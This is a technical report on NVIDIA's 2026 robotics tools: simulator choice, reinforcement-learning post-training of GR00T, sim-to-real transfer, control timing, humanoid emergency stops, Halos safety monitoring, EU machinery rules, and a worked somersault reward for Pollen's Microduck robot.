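Simulating cables is a stronger reason to choose Newton. In NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, a simulated robot inserts a refrigerator's water-hose connector into its housing. MuJoCo Warp calculates how the robot moves, VBD calculates how the hose bends, and the two exchange forces at every step. However, NVIDIA's *Newton Backend*, written during the beta phase, lists only MuJoCo Warp as validated in Isaac Lab and describes VBD as experimental. A team planning cable work should check whether the final release changed this.

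Newton can be faster than PhysX, though Nvidia's largest figures compare MuJoCo Warp with MJX, an earlier accelerated version of MuJoCo. Nvidia says MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast for walking and 475 times as fast for handling objects. It reported that the beta version of Newton was up to 65 per cent faster than PhysX for turning objects in the hand. Docca reports up to 2.5 times the training speed on a camera-based dexterity task, but this compares Isaac Lab 3.0 running Newton with Isaac Lab 2.3 running PhysX, so some of the improvement may come from other changes in the new version.

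NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning Workflows* shows that changing engines takes one extra word in the training command. But NVIDIA's *Solver Comparison* warns that teams usually have to retune their settings afterwards, because solvers handle contact and friction differently.

The choice between PhysX and Newton probably matters little for a robot walking on a flat floor, and a team with a working PhysX project can stay with it. Newton is worth switching to for simulating cables, cloth or soft objects. Testing a finished policy on both engines is useful because a policy that works on only one has probably learned to exploit that engine's errors. In one of Nvidia's guides, developers train the four-legged robot ANYmal with Newton and then check its walking in other simulators before preparing it for the real world.

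### Improving GR00T 1.7 by reinforcement learning

One of the Berlin workflows for the DGX Station improves GR00T 1.7 through practice. News reports describe it in a single line, but NVIDIA's *RL Post-Training for VLA Models* explains how Isaac Lab trains GR00T models in this way, and the Berlin workflow probably follows a similar sequence:

1. Collect demonstrations in simulation, either from an operator or from a script.
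2. Train GR00T to imitate them.
3. Let the model attempt the task in Isaac Lab, and update it with PPO or a similar rule.

In Nvidia's example, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid assembles a trocar, a surgical tube through which instruments enter the body. The model receives images from a front camera and two wrist cameras, along with the positions of the arm and hand joints. It doesn't control the legs or waist, which keeps the task focused on the assembly.

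The demonstrations in the first two steps matter because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose the only reward is for a completed assembly and each attempt takes 30 seconds. At real-time speed, four simulated robots make 480 attempts in an hour. If the imitation-trained model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, it produces 24 successes, whereas a model starting from random movements would almost certainly produce none.

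Four is also the default number of simulated robots in Nvidia's example, a thousandth of the number commonly used to train a robot to walk. Each one needs camera images, which a model with 3 billion parameters has to process. Nvidia advises raising the number if the graphics processor has spare memory. Nvidia says the DGX Station has up to 748 GB of memory. That capacity explains why the company would choose it for this job.

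Another complication is that PPO needs the probability of each action, but GR00T turns a given sample of starting noise into exactly one movement. One solution is to add a little noise at each step between the starting noise and the finished movement. Each step then has a probability, which PPO can compare before and after an update.

A team also has to write a reward, which imitation doesn't require. *RL with IsaacLab*, a guide from RLinf, the open-source project that supplies the training software for Nvidia's example, uses a custom version of a block-stacking task with rewards added. A reward for stacking blocks is fairly easy to write because the simulator tracks each block's position, but a reward for folding a shirt neatly is harder.

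Neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 (2026), in *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN*, gives GR00T 1.7's success rate before and after the Berlin workflow, so teams have no published figure for how much it helps. The method should remain useful as the models change, since MicroAGI, which trains robots to handle network cables, already uses reinforcement learning with GR00T 2.

### Training dexterous hands

The second Berlin workflow trains dexterous skills, which need careful control of many fingers. These are hard to learn by trial and error because early attempts almost always fail. For example, a hand trying to turn a bolt between its fingertips with random movements usually drops it within a second, before the policy has learned anything about turning.

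A common solution is a curriculum, in which the task starts easy and becomes harder. The hand might first practise holding the bolt in weak gravity, then in normal gravity, and then start to turn it. Nvidia included this kind of curriculum in a grasping workflow in September 2025.

NVIDIA's *Streamline Robot Learning with Whole-Body Control and Enhanced Teleoperation* describes two other methods for dexterous work that Isaac Lab 2.3 added. Automatic domain randomisation makes the simulated physics more varied as the policy improves. Population-based training trains several policies at once with different settings. The program periodically replaces the weakest policies with copies of the strongest and slightly changes the copies' settings. Training eight policies takes roughly eight times the computing power of training one.

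The Berlin workflow may well use some of these methods, but the news reports don't specify which. They also don't name any robot hand, so a laboratory waiting for the Agile ONE SN should check whether the workflow supports the robot's Wuji hands before planning experiments around it.

### Closing the sim-to-real gap

Delays add to the sim-to-real gap, as do inaccurate simulations of friction and motors. If a real camera image reaches the policy 20 milliseconds late, a hand moving at half a metre per second is a centimetre from where the image shows it.

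The most widely used remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. Training then looks for the weights θ with the highest average return across all the variations:

maximise E[*G*(θ, ξ)]

Here ξ stands for the properties that vary, such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay. Engineers hope the real robot's properties will fall within the simulated range.

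For example, if the half-kilogram metal part from the discussion of simulated objects has a real friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two fingers must press with at least 4.9 newtons to hold it. If training varies the coefficient between 0.4 and 0.9, a policy that always uses the same force needs about 6.1 newtons per finger to hold the part across that range, which is also enough on the real robot. Extending the range down to 0.1 would raise the force to 24.5 newtons, which could crush something fragile. Too much randomisation therefore makes a policy clumsy, unless it can use touch sensors or memory to work out how slippery the object is and adjust its grip.

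Measuring the real machine makes a narrower range possible. Electric motors, for example, lose torque as they speed up. A simple approximation is:

*τ*(ω) = *τ₀*(1 − ω/ω₀)

Here *τ₀* is the torque at zero speed, *ω* is the motor's speed, and *ω₀* is the speed at which no torque remains. A joint that delivers 140 newton-metres when still would deliver only 70 at half its top speed. A simulator that always allowed 140 could teach a humanoid to catch its balance with a fast step its real legs can't make. Isaac Sim, the simulator associated with Isaac Lab, gained speed-dependent torque limits and a more realistic model of joint friction in version 5.0, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. Developers still need to measure their own robot to set the values.

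Lightwheel, which makes simulation-ready objects, tunes them for Newton using real-world measurements. This matters for cables, because their stiffness affects how hard they push back on the connector when the robot bends them and how far they sag out of position.

The last remedy is to correct the policy on the robot. If the arm consistently stops 3 mm short of a socket, the team can train a small second policy that adds a correction to the first one's commands. Training it on 200 one-minute attempts would occupy a robot for more than three hours, plus the time to reset the parts. The team can also use the failed attempts to adjust the simulator and then train again, which takes longer but may help with more than one task.

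### How well contact-heavy skills transfer

The best way to measure the gap between simulation and hardware is to run the same policy in both and count the successes in each. Nvidia and its partners have shown impressive contact-heavy work with the new tools, but the accounts of that work don't include these counts.

MicroAGI's Ethernet cable work is the most relevant case. It uses a GR00T 2 model, trained by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton, to control a YAM robot arm. MicroAGI also automated how the simulated environments are created and calibrated, which could save a lot of engineering time. Docca doesn't report how often the arm succeeds in simulation or in reality.

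Skild AI is using Newton to train policies for assembling racks of graphics processors, which includes inserting connectors and placing and fastening boards. NVIDIA says the detailed contact models are accurate enough for policies to transfer reliably to real assembly lines, but gives no results from a real line. Samsung's refrigerator project is even less direct evidence of transfer, because Samsung plans to use Newton to generate training data for robot models.

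Older assembly research is more encouraging. In AutoMate, a 2024 project, researchers from Nvidia and the University of Southern California trained policies to fit together pairs of parts, such as plugs and sockets. Separate policies solved 80 assemblies in simulation, each succeeding about 80 per cent of the time or more. When the researchers moved policies to a real arm without further training, performance was similar or better. SRSA, a 2025 project, built on this work by reusing skills from related assemblies. Its policies, trained in simulation, succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average on real hardware.

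These results show that simulation can prepare a robot for rigid parts that fit closely together, which is encouraging for gears. They are much weaker evidence about cables because a cable, unlike a plug, changes shape when the robot pushes it. In a factory, even a 90 per cent success rate would mean 100 failures in every 1,000 insertions, so the robot would also need a reliable way to notice a failed attempt and try again.

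## Running the policy on the robot safely

A policy trained in simulation has to run on the robot's own computer fast enough to keep up with the joints. The robot also needs a safety system that works when the policy is wrong.

### From camera frame to joint

Suppose a humanoid is lowering a metal part into a box and its elbow has to bend by about one degree. The movement goes through five stages:

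1. The wrist camera takes a picture and sends it to the robot's Jetson Thor.
2. GR00T combines the picture with the instruction and the current joint positions, and plans 16 actions. At 50 actions per second, each one covers 20 milliseconds.
3. A faster controller fills in the movement between actions. If the plan takes the elbow from 0.80 to 0.82 radians in 20 milliseconds, a controller running at 1 kHz sends 20 targets, each 0.001 radians beyond the last.
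4. The motor controller compares each target with the measured angle and calculates a torque.
5. The motor turns the joint, a sensor measures the new angle, and the fourth stage repeats a millisecond later.

A common rule for the fourth stage is:

*τ* = *K*ₚ(*q*′ − *q*) + *K*d(*v*′ − *v*)

Here *q*′ and *v*′ are the target angle and speed, and *q* and *v* are the measured ones. *K*ₚ sets how stiffly the joint holds its position, and *K*d damps the movement. If *K*ₚ is 100 newton-metres per radian and the elbow is 0.02 radians behind its target angle but moving at its target speed, the motor applies 2 newton-metres.

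Balance usually needs its own fast controller because GR00T responds too slowly to keep a standing robot upright. A small uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about *e*^(*t*/*T*) in *t* seconds, where *T* = √(*h*/*g*) and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. For the Agile ONE SN, *h* is roughly 0.7 m, so *T* is about 0.27 seconds. The lean therefore grows by 8 per cent in 20 milliseconds and more than triples in 320 milliseconds.

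### A timing budget

The hands of the Agile ONE SN need a command every millisecond (1 kHz). GR00T is far slower, but it gains time by planning several actions at once. Sixteen actions at 50 per second last 320 milliseconds, so the next plan has to arrive within that time or the robot runs out of actions.

The limit on the model itself is much tighter, because part of each plan is out of date when it arrives. Suppose the robot takes 45 milliseconds to capture and prepare a picture and 5 to pass the finished plan to the controller. If the model takes *m* milliseconds, the plan arrives *m* + 50 milliseconds after the picture. The controller should skip the actions meant for that period, since going back to them could pull the arm backwards. If the model starts a new plan as soon as it finishes the last, the next one arrives 2*m* + 50 milliseconds after the first picture. To avoid a gap:

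2*m* + 50 ≤ 320, so *m* ≤ 135 milliseconds

GR00T 2's Turbo model takes about 125 milliseconds to calculate each plan. With plans of the same length, the total time would be 300 milliseconds, leaving 20 to spare. If one calculation took 150 milliseconds, the next plan would be 5 milliseconds late.

Average speed is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot will run smoothly. At 125 milliseconds per plan, the model makes 28,800 plans an hour. If one in a thousand takes too long, the robot runs out of actions about 29 times an hour.

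Planning 32 actions at a time would double the time covered to 640 milliseconds. But the later actions would be based on an older picture, which is a problem if somebody moves the box.

### What to do when a plan is late

When the actions run out, the arm should slow to a stop rather than carry on at its last speed. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from half a metre per second takes 0.2 seconds and 5 cm. Meanwhile, the fingers should keep their grip on the part, and the balance controller should keep the robot standing.

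When the late plan arrives, the controller should discard any actions whose time has passed. If the arm has already stopped, it is safer to discard the whole plan and make another from a new picture. After several late plans in a row, the robot should put the part down if it can, move into a stable posture and wait for a person.

A robot can also be dangerous when it isn't moving. An arm that has stopped against someone's chest will keep pushing if its target position is a few centimetres further on, so the controller needs to limit force as well as speed.

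### How Isaac OS is meant to keep time

Isaac OS connects the model to the sensors and motors. According to 凤凰网, it supports "deterministic" real-time operation both in simulation and on a physical robot, so each step should run in a known order and within a known time. Nvidia built Isaac OS on Holoscan, its software for processing sensor data, and released a new version of Holoscan just before the Berlin announcement; NVIDIA's *Introducing Holoscan 5* (2026) is dated 20 October.

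The main idea in Holoscan 5 is that developers declare timing in advance. As NVIDIA's *Overview* explains, the developer of each component specifies what triggers it, which sensor readings it uses and what happens if a reading is missing or too old. Holoscan checks the whole arrangement before anything runs and rejects it if it can't work. This check should catch, for example, a controller that needs pictures less than 50 milliseconds old from a camera that sends one every 100 milliseconds.

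Holoscan also limits how much data can wait in a queue. If a camera sends 60 pictures a second and the next component can process only 50, an unlimited queue grows by ten pictures every second. After ten seconds, the component is processing a picture that is about 1.7 seconds old. Holoscan can drop the oldest picture when the queue is full, so the robot acts on recent information.

Programs competing for the same processor can also cause delays. In an NVIDIA (2026) tutorial on making a robot arm feel weightless, a program reads the arm's joints 400 times a second and calculates the torque needed to support the arm's weight, so a person can guide it by hand. The program runs the whole loop on one thread, which avoids delays from passing work between threads. Reserving a processor core for that thread cut the longest delays by a factor of about 5 in the C++ version and 9.6 in the Python version,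 according to the tutorial's AI-generated summary.

These figures refer to the delay that only one cycle in 10,000 exceeds. At 400 cycles a second, that happens about every 25 seconds, often enough to matter. But the summary gives only ratios, and the benefit depends on the original delay. If a loop has 2.5 milliseconds for each cycle, cutting the delay from 5 milliseconds to 1 would bring it within that limit, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 would make little difference.

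The previous version, Holoscan 4.0, introduced a way to run a whole chain of calculations on the graphics processor without the main processor scheduling each step. NVIDIA (2026) says this greatly reduces jitter, the variation in delay from one cycle to the next.

Isaac OS can't speed up a slow model, and neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 reports how the system performs on a humanoid. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists the robotics module for Holoscan, the software underneath Isaac OS, as planned for a later release, and the developers of the weightless arm wrote their own components to read its joints and command its motors. A laboratory should check which robots and sensors Isaac OS supports before moving a project to it.

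A running Holoscan program "fails closed", which normally means that it stops instead of continuing with bad data. That is sensible for an arm bolted to a table, but on a two-legged robot the balance controller has to keep running after the rest of the program stops.

### Isaac ROS 5.0 is a different product

Isaac OS is easy to confuse with Isaac ROS, which Nvidia updated a month earlier. ROS is open-source robot software with nearly 1.3 million users, according to Washabaugh (2026) in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*. Isaac ROS adds packages to it that run on Nvidia's processors.

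| Software | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac ROS 5.0 | Adds Nvidia's accelerated packages to ROS | 22 September 2026 |
| Holoscan 5 | Runs sensor processing, AI models and control on a declared schedule | 20 October 2026 |
| Isaac OS | Uses Holoscan to connect models, sensors, controllers and robot hardware | 21 October 2026 |

Much of version 5.0 is for developers who use AI agents to write robot software. It includes instructions for agents on setting up a robot or adapting a depth-sensing model to a particular camera. FoundationPose, a model that finds an object's position and orientation, also comes in a version that tracks objects up to 5.5 times faster.

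ROS can also run fast control loops. The tool *Isaac ROS Deploy* can run trained policies in two ways, according to an unofficial copy of its documentation. One runs the policy inside the robot's control loop and suits policies that use only joint and motion sensors, such as a walking policy. The other runs the models on a separate inference server, which probably suits a large camera-based model such as GR00T better. A safety controller can introduce a new policy gradually and stop movements it detects as unsafe.

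A laboratory with years of working ROS code has little reason to replace it with Isaac OS before Nvidia publishes timing results. Isaac OS is more attractive for a new project where several sensors and a large model must share one computer.

### What Jetson Thor's figures mean

Jetson Thor's headline speed is 2,070 trillion calculations a second on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Nvidia's specification gives this speed for "sparse" models, in which two of every four weights are zero and the processor skips them. The speed is half that, 1,035 trillion, for an ordinary, dense model, and about an eighth, 259 trillion, for a dense model that uses 16-bit numbers.

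A team can convert GR00T to four-bit numbers, but the rounding may make its movements less accurate. Removing half the weights is a bigger change and usually requires more training. The team should repeat its tests on the robot after either step.

GR00T 1.7's 3 billion parameters take up about 6 GB at 16 bits each, so Jetson Thor's 128 GB of memory leaves plenty of room for a second model that plans the job. Memory speed may be a tighter limit. Jetson Thor can read 273 GB a second, so reading all of GR00T's weights once takes at least 22 milliseconds. At four bits per weight, it would take at least 5.5 milliseconds.

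The computer's power setting also affects the timing budget, because a lower setting saves battery but can make each plan take longer. According to NVIDIA, the computer in the June reference humanoid can run at 40 to 130 watts, and the robot's 0.972 kWh battery lasts about three hours. The whole robot therefore uses about 324 watts on average. The computer would account for 12 per cent of that at its lowest setting and 40 per cent at its highest.

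Few speeds have been published for GR00T running on a robot's own computer. The 64 milliseconds for GR00T N1 came from a data-centre processor, and neither NVIDIA's June release nor Docca gives a time for GR00T 1.7 on Jetson Thor. A team should time its own model on the robot for at least an hour, with the cameras and other software running, and record the slowest planning times as well as the average.

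### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robot with good timing and a high success rate can still be unsafe. The main international standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous use at SIL 3, one of its strictest levels. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a policy meets this limit, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 2,000 robots running day and night for 20 months. They would have to start again after each change to the policy. Engineers therefore put the protection in a separate, simpler system whose design they can check.

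For most factory machines, the simplest protection is to cut the power. Because that can make a standing humanoid fall, the engineers of the Agile ONE SN have to choose between three kinds of stop, which the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 numbers from 0 to 2:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

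An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 1 is usually better for a standing humanoid because the robot can stop its arms at once, lower itself to its knees and then switch off. European machinery law allows this. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and lets it trigger protective movements where necessary.

Kneeling takes time, though, and somebody may be walking towards the robot. Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to detect the person and two seconds to kneel, the person covers 1.6 × 2.1 ≈ 3.4 metres. A 1.4-metre robot can hit someone about 1.4 metres away if it topples, so it would have to start reacting when the person was about 4.8 metres away. Some laboratories are barely that wide, so it may be more practical to slow the robot down when someone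 enters the room and to use a gantry for risky experiments.

A controlled stop also depends on the legs, sensors and balance software still working. If one of these has failed, cutting the power may be the only option. The designers have to decide in advance which faults should lead to a controlled stop and which should cut the power.

NVIDIA says the emergency stop on the June robot's remote control disengages the robot "safely", but the release doesn't specify a stop category. A buyer should ask for the category in writing and test the button with the robot hanging from a gantry. The test should include a stop with one foot off the ground, because a robot that can stop safely on two feet may not be able to mid-step.

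### What Halos and IGX Thor monitor

Nvidia's safety system for robots is Halos, which the company extended from self-driving cars in June 2026. It runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer with the same advertised speed and memory as Jetson Thor. Nvidia says the main difference is IGX Thor's safety hardware.

The most important part of that hardware is the safety island, a small processor that is physically separate from the processors that run the AI and has its own power, clock and connections. If the main processors freeze, the safety island can still send a stop signal. IGX Thor also monitors its own voltage, temperature and clock speed, tests its memory and circuits for hidden faults, and detects when a graphics calculation has stalled. Halos collects the errors and passes them to the safety island.

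These checks detect a broken computer. A healthy computer can still run a policy that swings an arm at somebody's head, so the robot also needs to know where people are. Nvidia's open-source "outside-in" design does this with cameras fixed around the workplace:

1. One program tracks people and machines across the cameras and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A second program checks whether the pictures are still reliable. A blocked camera or a failed light can invalidate them.
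3. A third combines the events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. Software on the safety island decides whether to slow the robot, stop it or leave it alone.

NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Its own sensors often misidentify the trailer walls as obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. When the cameras confirm that the area is empty, Halos switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions so it can work faster. If a person enters or a camera becomes unreliable, Halos turns the safety functions back on.

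This may well be efficient, but a person the cameras miss has less protection than before. NVIDIA writes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", which is an overstatement. The certification body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the design as a safety concept, a much earlier stage than certifying a forklift at work in a warehouse.

A research laboratory could use the same cameras more cautiously, to slow a humanoid when someone comes in, while always keeping its onboard protection on. The humanoid's maker would still have to translate the signals into actions for the robot. A forklift can respond to "stop" by braking its wheels, but a humanoid has to stop its arms and lower itself without falling.

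Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, reports that Agility Robotics was the first company to use Halos. Agility, whose customers include Amazon and Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada, is building Halos into the system that its humanoid Digit uses to detect people. At the June launch, Agility still had to complete an inspection and obtain final certification from an outside body.

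Nvidia's own accredited laboratory inspects whether a company has integrated Halos correctly. An independent certifier, such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, then assesses the complete robot. The earlier inspection can save work because the certifier doesn't have to examine the computer from scratch. But a computer that is "capable" of SIL 3 doesn't guarantee that the robot meets SIL 3, since a weak brake or a badly placed sensor can still make the robot unsafe.

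For the Agile ONE SN, all of this is still a plan. 凤凰网 reported in October that Agile Robots had not yet connected the robot's own safety functions to Halos, and on 5 December Rojas still described the integration as planned. The robot also carries Jetson Thor, while Halos runs on IGX Thor. Agile Robots may plan to add an IGX Thor outside the robot, connected to cameras in the room, or more safety electronics inside it. Buyers should ask which, because an external system would protect people only in rooms that have one.

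The Halos operating software was in early access at the June launch. NVIDIA says the robotics middleware, the software that connects a robot's components, is not yet for safety applications. Until that changes, a team can use Isaac OS to run the policy but should rely on something else to protect people.

### Protection against tampering

Someone who can change a robot's software can also disable its protection. Secure boot reduces this risk by checking each program before it starts. The robot's maker signs the software with a private key and stores a matching value permanently in the chip. At start-up, the chip checks the signature on the first program, and each program then checks the next. If somebody has altered a program, its signature no longer matches and the computer does not run it.

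Jetson computers support secure boot, but the robot's maker has to set it up, and neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 mentions it for the Agile ONE SN. Secure boot may be inconvenient for research groups, which change their software constantly. A good compromise is to lock the safety software and motor limits while leaving the policy open to change.

Secure boot doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password after the robot has started. It protects a policy file only if the software also checks that file's signature. A laboratory should keep the robot on a separate network, change its default passwords and control who can install a new policy.

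Sensor data also needs protection, because a false camera image could hide a person. Halos can encrypt the data sent between the sensors and IGX Thor and verify that each connected device is genuine. The Agile ONE SN may also lack this protection when it goes on sale.

### The rules for a humanoid sold in Europe

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The first printed version gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date. Because the Agile ONE SN is due in early 2027, its first deliveries could fall on either side of the change. Each robot comes under the law that applies on the date Agile Robots first supplies it in the EU, so two identical robots could come under different laws.

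Both laws exempt machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. The European Commission's guide to the old directive limits this exemption to equipment for particular research projects and does not extend it to general research machines that stay in the laboratory. A one-off leg that a university builds for a single experiment could therefore qualify, but a humanoid that Agile Robots makes in the hundreds and sells to many institutions probably doesn't.

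Agile Robots would therefore have to assess the risks, document how it has reduced them and put a CE mark on the robot. Manufacturers can often do this without an outside assessor, but the regulation requires one for certain machines in which a "self-evolving" machine-learning system performs a safety function. An AI system that detects people and stops the robot performs a safety function, while a GR00T policy that only packs boxes does not. It is less clear whether a trained model with fixed weights counts as self-evolving, so a company planning to use one for safety should get legal advice early.

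The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software against accidental or deliberate corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act will add broader security duties for connected products from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to notify the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI built into machinery don't begin before August 2027, too late to affect the first Agile robots.

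Technical standards are voluntary, but they give manufacturers a recognised way to meet the law. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of control systems. The most relevant standard for a humanoid is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still in development in June 2026, when Nvidia launched Halos for robots and described itself as an active contributor to it. Agile Robots should check the standard's status with ISO before the first sale. Once finished, it would give manufacturers a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU recognised a European version and listed it in its Official Journal. Without that listing, Agile Robots has to justify its own solution to falling.

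A laboratory that buys the robot must also assess the risks to its staff and students. It can become legally responsible as the manufacturer if it changes the robot in a way that creates a new hazard and requires new protection. Training a new policy within the limits set by Agile Robots is the robot's intended use, but fitting much stronger arms or removing a speed limit could count as a substantial modification. The laboratory should therefore agree with Agile Robots in advance on which changes it may make.

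## The Microduck as a small worked case

The Microduck, a duck-shaped robot, appeared on stage with Jensen Huang in Berlin, but it is not an Nvidia product. Pollen Robotics, a French company owned by Hugging Face, launched it on 27 August 2026, almost eight weeks before the keynote. Pollen has published the robot's software and training tools, so outsiders can follow one of its skills from the simulator to the robot in more detail than they can for either reference humanoid.

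Former researchers from the French institute Inria founded Pollen in Bordeaux in 2016. When Hugging Face bought the company in April 2025, it had about 20 employees and was selling a $70,000 research humanoid called Reachy 2, according to Fortune (2025). Pollen's first consumer robot, Reachy Mini, sits on a desk and talks. Pollen Robotics' *Meet Microduck* explains that the company then wanted a small robot whose main job was to move.

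### What $399 buys

The Microduck is 25 cm tall and 14 cm wide, and weighs less than 800 g. It has 15 motors, a front camera, two motion sensors and a beak that can grip. Its small lidar measures distance on an 8 by 8 grid of points, which is enough to detect a wall but not to make out a pencil. It runs for about an hour on a removable camera battery. Popa (2026), in *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*, says it can lift at most about 100 g, so it can pick up a sock or a marker pen but not a full mug.

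The Microduck costs $399 before taxes and shipping, which Pollen calls an introductory price, and comes with a game controller. Roller skates are sold separately, as is a $119 pack of three spare motors, which is probably worth buying for anyone planning to train new movements.

The robot is only partly open. Pollen Robotics' *Microduck* lists the whole software stack under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the company has also published the trained policies. The mechanical and electronic designs are closed. In its *Press kit*, Pollen Robotics asks journalists not to call the robot open-source hardware, although the product page advertises an "open-source biped". Owners can therefore change how the robot walks, but they have no official drawings for making a new leg.

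The published policies come as ONNX files, a standard format for running a trained network. According to *Train and Run Official Microduck Motions*, a guide from the hardware company Seeed Studio, these files leave out the critic and the other information needed to resume training. Anyone who wants to improve the official walk with the same method has to train a new policy with Pollen's code.

### What happened on stage

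Huang brought four Microducks on stage near the end of the keynote. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026), which retells a Business Insider report:

1. Huang told the ducks to take a nap. One kept walking for a while before it fell over like the others.
2. He asked for somersaults. Apparently only two ducks did one.
3. Another duck lagged behind, tripped and got up by itself. Huang told it to pay attention and called it over, and it eventually came closer and sat down.

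Reports disagree about whether the falls at nap time were a failure. Schock's *Knuddel-Alarm 🦆 Nvidias Roboter-Enten rocken die Herzen ❤️* (2026) treats them as a mishap, but that post was written with AI tools and relies on Reuters for the scene. Reuters, in the story carried by KSL, wrote that three ducks "promptly keeled over" and the fourth needed extra persuasion, which implies that they were meant to fall. ETNews' *앞구르기하는 오리 로봇 뭐야?* (2026), a Korean report based on TechCrunch, says the ducks fell over as if napping in response to Huang's voice. The Hindi-language news site Jagran (2026) also includes lying down among the actions they performed on command.

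The falls were therefore almost certainly planned. The real failures were the late nap, the missing somersaults and the trip. Liang's criticism of the robots' motion control fits the trip, but the duck's recovery was a success, since getting up after a fall is one of the skills Pollen trained.

It is less clear how Huang's words reached the motors. The Microduck has microphones, but the guides to its software describe people triggering skills with a game controller, a keyboard or a typed command. On stage, speech-recognition software or a person out of sight could have triggered them. If the duck did not follow an order, the order may have been misheard, or the duck may have received the right command and failed to carry it out. Unless we know which happened, the demonstration is poor evidence of how well the Microduck recognizes speech or carries out commands.

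### A somersault in simulation

The somersault is a good skill to follow because it is hard and Pollen has published both the policy and its training task. The project calls it a "roulade", French for a roll. *Policies* on Hugging Face, a copy of the project's notes, lists it among nine policy files. The others cover standing, walking, sitting, picking things up, kicking with each foot, and skating upright or crouched. Pollen mentions seven trained moves in its marketing, so it must count them differently there.

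The project trains the Microduck in DeepMind's MuJoCo simulator. Its guides use mjlab, a separate framework organised much like Isaac Lab, although Jagran tags its story with Isaac Sim. The project's overlap with Nvidia's platform is MuJoCo Warp, the main solver in Newton.

At each step, the policy receives 61 numbers:

- 3 for how fast the body is turning
- 3 for the direction of gravity, which show how far the body is leaning
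- 42 for the joints, or three for each of 14 motors
- 13 for the command, covering the speed and the positions of the head and body

It returns 14 numbers, one for each of those motors. The fifteenth motor presumably opens the beak. The inputs don't include camera images, so the duck somersaults without vision, relying on its sense of balance and joint positions. Other software has to process the camera images, for example to follow a laser dot, and then steer the duck through the walking policy.

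The developer then needs a reward. Seeed Studio's *Create a Custom Microduck Motion* names the file that defines the roll and recommends it as a template for fast movements, but does not list its reward terms. The main difficulty is the same as in learning to walk: standing still can score better than trying. Suppose, in a simple invented reward, that each attempt scores

*R* = min(*θ*/360, 1) + 3*u*

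where *θ* is how many degrees the duck has rolled forwards, and *u* is 1 if it finishes on its feet and 0 if it doesn't. A complete somersault scores 4, and a half roll that ends on the duck's back scores 0.5. But standing still scores 3. If every failed attempt is a half roll, trying beats standing still only when the probability of success *p* satisfies

4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 3, so *p* > 0.71

A policy early in training succeeds far less often than that, so it would learn not to attempt the roll. One solution is to award the 3 points for standing only after the duck has rolled all the way round. Standing still then scores nothing, and even a half roll is an improvement. Seeed Studio recommends watching the reward for the main task during training as well as the total, because a policy can improve on everything else without ever completing the movement.

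Seeed Studio fully documents the reward for its own example, in which the duck moves one foot forwards and the other back. The reward scores how closely the joints follow a planned pose, whether both feet stay flat on the ground and whether they end up about 9.5 cm apart. It also includes terms for staying upright and for avoiding joint limits, collisions and sudden changes in the commands. After 1,000 rounds of training on 2,048 simulated ducks, the policy completed 12-second attempts, or two full cycles of the six-second movement, without falling.

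For new movements, the guide recommends training in three stages. The duck first discovers the movement from an easy starting position, with few disturbances. The second stage gives more weight to finishing the movement properly. In the last stage, the program varies the friction and starting position, pushes the duck and adds backlash, the small amount of play in a motor's gears. Backlash matters a lot on a cheap robot because if a joint can move by two degrees before its gears engage, a policy trained on perfect gears will make constant small errors.

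A hobbyist can do this training. *MicroDuck RL* on Hugging Face presents a walking policy trained on 4,096 simulated ducks in just under two hours, using one RTX 5090. If each duck took 24 steps in each of the 6,000 rounds of updates, a common setting, the run gathered about 590 million steps, or about 137 days of simulated walking. The policy follows a commanded speed less accurately than Pollen's own, but it is a respectable result for an evening's work by someone outside the company.

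### What AI agents and an RTX Spark could do

Nvidia also used the ducks to promote RTX Spark, a chip for personal computers that run AI agents. ETNews took its picture of Huang and the robots from the RTX Spark account on X. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Launch RTX Spark Superchip for Local AI Agent Integration*, the chip combines a 20-core processor with a 6,144-core graphics processor and supports up to 128 GB of shared memory. A computer with this chip could hold a fairly large language model and train a duck, though doing both at once might be slow.

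An agent could do much of this work, because creating a task means editing text files and starting training runs with typed commands. It could change a reward, run a short test with 64 simulated ducks, read the results and try again. A person should still watch the simulated duck before accepting a policy, since a high score may come from a flaw in the reward.

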